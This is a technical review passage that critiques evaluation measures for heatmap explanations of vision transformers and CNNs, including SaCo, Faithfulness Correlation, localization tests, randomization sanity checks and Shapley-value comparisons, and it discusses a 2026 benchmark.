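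A second problem is that some models barely react to masking. Jiang and colleagues removed more squares from their minimal sufficient sets and counted the smaller sets that still preserved at least half of the network's confidence. ResNet50 had about 297 such sets per image, DeiT-S 2,408 and Swin-T 7,268. A version of DeiT-S trained to imitate a CNN had only 468, so this tolerance depends on training as well as architecture. A deletion score therefore depends partly on how well the model tolerates masking. It can be used to compare two heatmaps of the same network, but a better score on a different network doesn't mean the method explains that network better.

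### SaCo, a test that masks one group at a time

Wu and colleagues propose a different masking test, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo). It sorts the pixels by relevance and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten. It then masks each group alone with the image's mean colour and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. For every pair of groups, the more relevant one should cause at least as large a fall. If it does, SaCo adds the difference between the groups' total relevances to the score. Otherwise, it subtracts that difference. Let $s_i$ be the total relevance of group $i$, with groups numbered from most to least relevant, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the pair is in the expected order and −1 if not. Then

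$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|}$$

Suppose three groups have relevances of 6, 3 and 1, and masking them lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is in the right order with both of the others, which adds their differences in relevance, 3 and 5. The second and third are in the wrong order, which subtracts 2. The score is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a random map scores zero on average.

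The table shows the average results on ImageNet for ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. ATTCAT combines token features with gradients and attention.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' simpler method | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Chefer and colleagues' original method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
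| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

These results support weighting attention by gradients. With ten groups, adding gradients to the last layer's attention raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining attention across layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245.

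But SaCo's ranking of methods depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT scores below raw attention with five groups and almost level with the best method with twenty. Because SaCo masks each group alone, it also shares leave-one-out's weakness with repeated evidence, which You et al. observed on long texts. Removing pixels cumulatively eventually removes every copy of the evidence, though Wu et al. criticize this approach for mixing the groups' effects.

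SaCo also ignores how much the effects differ. If masking one group lowers the probability by 0.0001 more than masking another, that counts as much as if it lowered it by 0.5 more, so small accidental differences can determine the score when masking barely changes the model's output. If masking has no effect, every pair ties. The published algorithm counts ties as correct, so any map with unequal group totals would score 1.

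SaCo's rank correlations with the four older measures were only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older measures correlated with each other at 0.48 on average. This may be because SaCo measures a neglected aspect of faithfulness, as Wu and colleagues argue, but a noisy test would also correlate weakly with the others. SaCo also consistently scores random maps near zero and most real methods above zero, which is better evidence for it.

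### Faithfulness Correlation

Faithfulness Correlation masks random sets of pixels instead of following the heatmap's ranking. It then correlates each set's total relevance with the resulting change in the model's output. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues report mean scores from −0.072 to 0.085 across 118 combinations of model and method, while the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. They conclude that the measure can't separate good explanations from bad ones on modern ViTs, because these models are so robust that masking an important region hardly changes their output.

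The measure clearly failed in these experiments, probably more because of its settings than because ViTs tolerate missing regions. The results were just as close to zero on ResNet-50, which tolerates missing regions much less well. The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, which reports the same range of means, masked 224 randomly scattered features at a time, or at most 0.45% of the 50,176 pixels in an image. SaCo with ten groups masks about 5,000 pixels at a time, and it found large differences between methods on ViTs.

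The benchmark also used only 20 random sets per image, although the software's default is 100. The correlation between two unrelated quantities, calculated from $n$ pairs, has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For 20 pairs this is 0.229, almost exactly the reported noise. Twenty random sets would therefore produce this much noise on any model, and using 100 would reduce it to about 0.10.

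Comparing the means with the noise of single images is also misleading, because averaging reduces noise. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a mean would be about 0.007. The 90 means in the benchmark's table typically differ from zero by 0.03, which would be about four standard errors, a small but real effect. With 100 images, the sample size given in the HiLRP paper, the standard error would be 0.023, and most of these values could be due to chance. The two papers report different sample sizes, so it is unclear whether the measure found tiny differences or none.

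The benchmark's Friedman test is a better check of whether Faithfulness Correlation separates the methods. It ranks 11 methods on each of the eight architectures and tests whether some rank consistently higher than others. The p-value was 0.57, so there was no sign of a consistent ranking. With only eight architectures, this doesn't prove that the methods are equally faithful. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they tested and suggest varying them in future work.

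### Overlap with the object

Tests that measure how much a heatmap overlaps with the object assume that a good classifier uses the object. When the network relies on the background instead, these tests give a low score to a faithful map and a high score to a map that outlines the object, which hides a problem the user would want to find.

When photographs show large, centred objects, a heatmap can also score well just by highlighting the middle of the image. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues scored a fixed, central Gaussian blob that used neither the photograph nor the network. It got the maximum Pointing Game score and the highest average precision and IoU of all the maps they compared.

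The blob isn't faithful at all, so high average precision or IoU on these images isn't evidence of faithfulness. A heatmap that scores lower than the blob isn't necessarily worthless, because the blob would fail if the objects were away from the centre. The comparison mainly shows that localization results need a control like this. Nishankar and colleagues prefer to measure how much more relevance falls on the object than a uniform map would place there. In the HiLRP paper, however, they calculate this excess with bounding boxes instead of exact outlines, so background inside the box counts as part of the object.

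Another solution is to change the images. The grid test that Böhle and colleagues used arranges photographs in a grid, which removes the advantage of highlighting the centre. But the grid is an unusual image, and the test still counts highlighting anywhere in the right photograph as correct, even on the background.

### Randomizing the weights

A method could produce convincing maps by detecting edges in the photograph, without using what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) checks for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and comparing the maps from before and after. It randomizes the layers either one at a time, leaving the others trained, or cumulatively from the output downward. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. A related test trains a second network on shuffled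 labels and compares its maps with the original's.

The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed the check. Both had done well on other measures, so the check can detect a fault that those measures miss.

Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. HiT's maps changed considerably when the weights were randomized, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A useless method that displayed the output of a random number generator seeded with the weights would also pass, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different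 map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise doesn't just pass but gets close to the best possible score. A common way to compare the two maps is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small region, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is also near zero. Low similarity counts as success in this check, so the check favours methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients.

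A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers ignore a patch of plain sky, randomizing the upper layers can't make the output depend on it, so the sky should stay irrelevant. Skip connections preserve more structure, because they carry a layer's input past the randomized weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, a CNN with skip connections, the logits before and after were clearly correlated. They didn't report this experiment for ViTs, but a ViT has a skip connection around every attention step and every MLP, so its logits would probably stay correlated too.

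The check can therefore rank methods in the wrong order. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse on the randomization check than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but substantially better on a test that masked image regions with blurred copies. The result also depends on details of the procedure. In a study they cite, Integrated Gradients failed the check when the comparison used absolute values but passed when it kept the signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when different objects in the image determine the answer.

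Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP's maps also passed a randomization check. This shows that HiLRP doesn't ignore the network, but not whether it is more faithful than other methods that pass.

### Conservation and Shapley values

Nishankar and colleagues base their case for HiLRP mainly on conservation and agreement with Shapley values. Conservation alone is easy to satisfy. If the logit is 9.8, a map that scores each of the 196 patches 0.05 has the right total but contains no information about the image.

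Shapley values test how a method divides the score. One way to calculate them is to start with everything hidden, reveal the parts in random order, and credit each part with the change it causes. If we reveal part B, then A, then C, and the score rises from 0 to 1, then to 4, then to 5, B gets 1, A gets 3 and C gets 1. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

Each order requires about one forward pass per part. For the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues therefore sampled 64 orders per image and used segments, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, as the parts. With 50 segments, for example, this takes about 3,200 forward passes per image, compared with 3.2 million for single pixels. Most single pixels would also have too small an effect to measure.

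They then calculated the rank correlation between the segments' Shapley values and each method's scores, using 50 images:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradients | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.06. HiLRP is clearly better than Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2, while Nishankar and colleagues treat the differences on Swin and PVT as noise. That may be too cautious for PVT, where the difference is 0.082. Both methods explained the same images, so comparing them image by image might show a real advantage.

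Comparing a heatmap with Shapley values gives better evidence than localization, because the reference comes from the network's own behaviour. But computing Shapley values also requires running the network on many images with large parts masked, and the values depend on what fills the gaps. If Faithfulness Correlation is rejected because ViTs hardly react to masking, the same objection applies at least partly to Shapley values. It is weaker here because revealing the whole image step by step forces the total change to appear somewhere.

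The reference is also noisy, so even a perfect heatmap would have a correlation with it below 1. Nishankar and colleagues recommend taking more samples and using segments that follow the objects in the image.

The criteria favor HiLRP, because it was designed to conserve relevance and conservation is one of the two main tests in its evaluation. The Shapley test is fairer because it uses a rank correlation, which doesn't depend on the total relevance. On Swin-T, HiLRP scores nearly the same on this test as Grad-CAM, which isn't designed to conserve relevance. So there is no sign that conservation made the ranking of segments more accurate on that model.

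A map can pass both tests even if its individual scores are wrong. If three patches contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a logit of 1, a map that scores them 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 has the right total and the right order. Testing the claim that a patch supplied 30% of the logit requires comparing the patch's score with its true contribution.

### The August 2026 benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues don't propose a new heatmap method in their benchmark, so they have less reason to favour one. They compare 13 methods on eight architectures: ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. They use the same image set, image size and test settings throughout, and always explain the predicted class. Besides Faithfulness Correlation and the Pointing Game, they use Faithfulness Estimate, which hides 448 features per step and compares their relevance with the change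 in output. The other two tests measure how stable a map is under small changes to the image and how concentrated its relevance is.

The Friedman test covers the 11 methods that work on all eight architectures. GradientSHAP is a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values.

| Test | Best average rank | Significantly worse than the best | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | SmoothGrad | Plain gradients, gradient times input | 0.0007 |
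| Stability | RISE | GradientSHAP, LIME | 0.0003 |
| Concentration | LIME | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion, RISE | below 0.0001 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | None | None | 0.055 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | None | None | 1.0 |

A different method does best on each of the three tests that separate the methods. LIME produces the most concentrated maps, while RISE is significantly more stable but produces more diffuse maps. A map can be concentrated or stable without being faithful. A blank map is perfectly stable, and attention rollout is very stable on ViT-B/16 even though its map is almost flat. Nishankar and colleagues point out that concentration partly reflects resolution, because methods that score large superpixels can look more selective than methods that score pixels.

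Faithfulness Estimate came close to separating the methods, but its results are hard to interpret. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, although it located objects very well on both. The low score on MaxViT-S could mean that the model uses evidence outside the object, that the masking is unreliable, or both.

The benchmark's main conclusion is that results on CNNs are a poor guide to results on ViTs. The average rank correlation between architectures on the Pointing Game is 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). Shuffled rankings would give zero, so the rankings do agree somewhat. However, the models also differ in size, so architecture may not explain every difference.

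Some individual numbers are unreliable. Grad-CAM averaged an instability score of 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main table but only 0.27 in a second run with different software. In the second run it was no less stable on the ViT than on ResNet-50, where it scored 0.32, so its apparent weakness on plain ViTs may come from the software. AttnLRP's Pointing Game score on ViT-B is 0.83 in the benchmark and 0.78 in the HiLRP paper. The reported times are also odd, since SmoothGrad averages several gradients yet takes 21 milliseconds per image, while plain gradients take 32.

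Because the benchmark and the HiLRP paper probably present the same runs, their agreement about Faithfulness Correlation counts as one result, not two.

### Where the studies conflict

Only three methods appear in both Wu and colleagues' study and the August benchmark. The SaCo scores are averages over three plain ViTs, and the other columns are for ViT-B/16.

| Method | SaCo, 10 groups | Pointing Game | Faithfulness Estimate | Instability (lower is better) |
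|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.165 | 0.64 | 0.016 | 1.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.114 | 0.93 | 0.013 | 1.94 |
| Attention rollout | 0.245 | 0.64 | −0.120 | 0.09 |

Grad-CAM is the best of the three at locating objects and the worst on SaCo. One reason is that Wu and colleagues used Chefer and colleagues' attention-based version of Grad-CAM, while the benchmark used a token-based one. The tests also measure different things, because SaCo compares the effects of all the groups, including those in the background.

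The disagreement about rollout is harder to explain, because SaCo and Faithfulness Estimate are both supposed to measure faithfulness. Rollout ranks first of the three on SaCo but last on Faithfulness Estimate. SaCo masks ten times as much of the image at once, so its results may reflect whole regions, while Faithfulness Estimate's smaller masks mostly test fine detail that rollout's coarse map can't represent. Faithfulness Estimate may also be too noisy for a single architecture.

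The studies disagree most about CP-LRP. Wu and colleagues gave it a SaCo score of 0.016, no better than a random map. But on ViT-B/16, Achtibat and colleagues found that CP-LRP with the epsilon rule had a masking score almost twice as high as rollout's, and HiLRP, which uses CP-LRP for attention, matched Shapley values as well as any method tested on Swin. The rule used for linear layers probably explains part of the disagreement, since the gamma rule greatly reduces noise in ViT maps. Resolution may explain more of it. SaCo ranks single pixels, so when a map is noisy, the pixels in each group are scattered across the image and all the groups have similar effects. The Shapley test adds up relevance within each segment, which averages out much of the noise.

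The benchmark takes the absolute value of each heatmap before every test, so a patch that lowered the logit by 2 looks the same as one that raised it by 2. This hardly affects Grad-CAM or rollout, which have no negative scores, but it removes the signs from AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients heatmaps, which could otherwise improve their results on the faithfulness tests.

Wu and colleagues tested neither HiLRP nor AttnLRP, and the benchmark didn't include HiLRP. Running SaCo on both methods, once with single pixels and once with segments, would show how much of the conflict comes from noise. The same experiment on hierarchical models would also evaluate HiLRP on a test its authors didn't choose.
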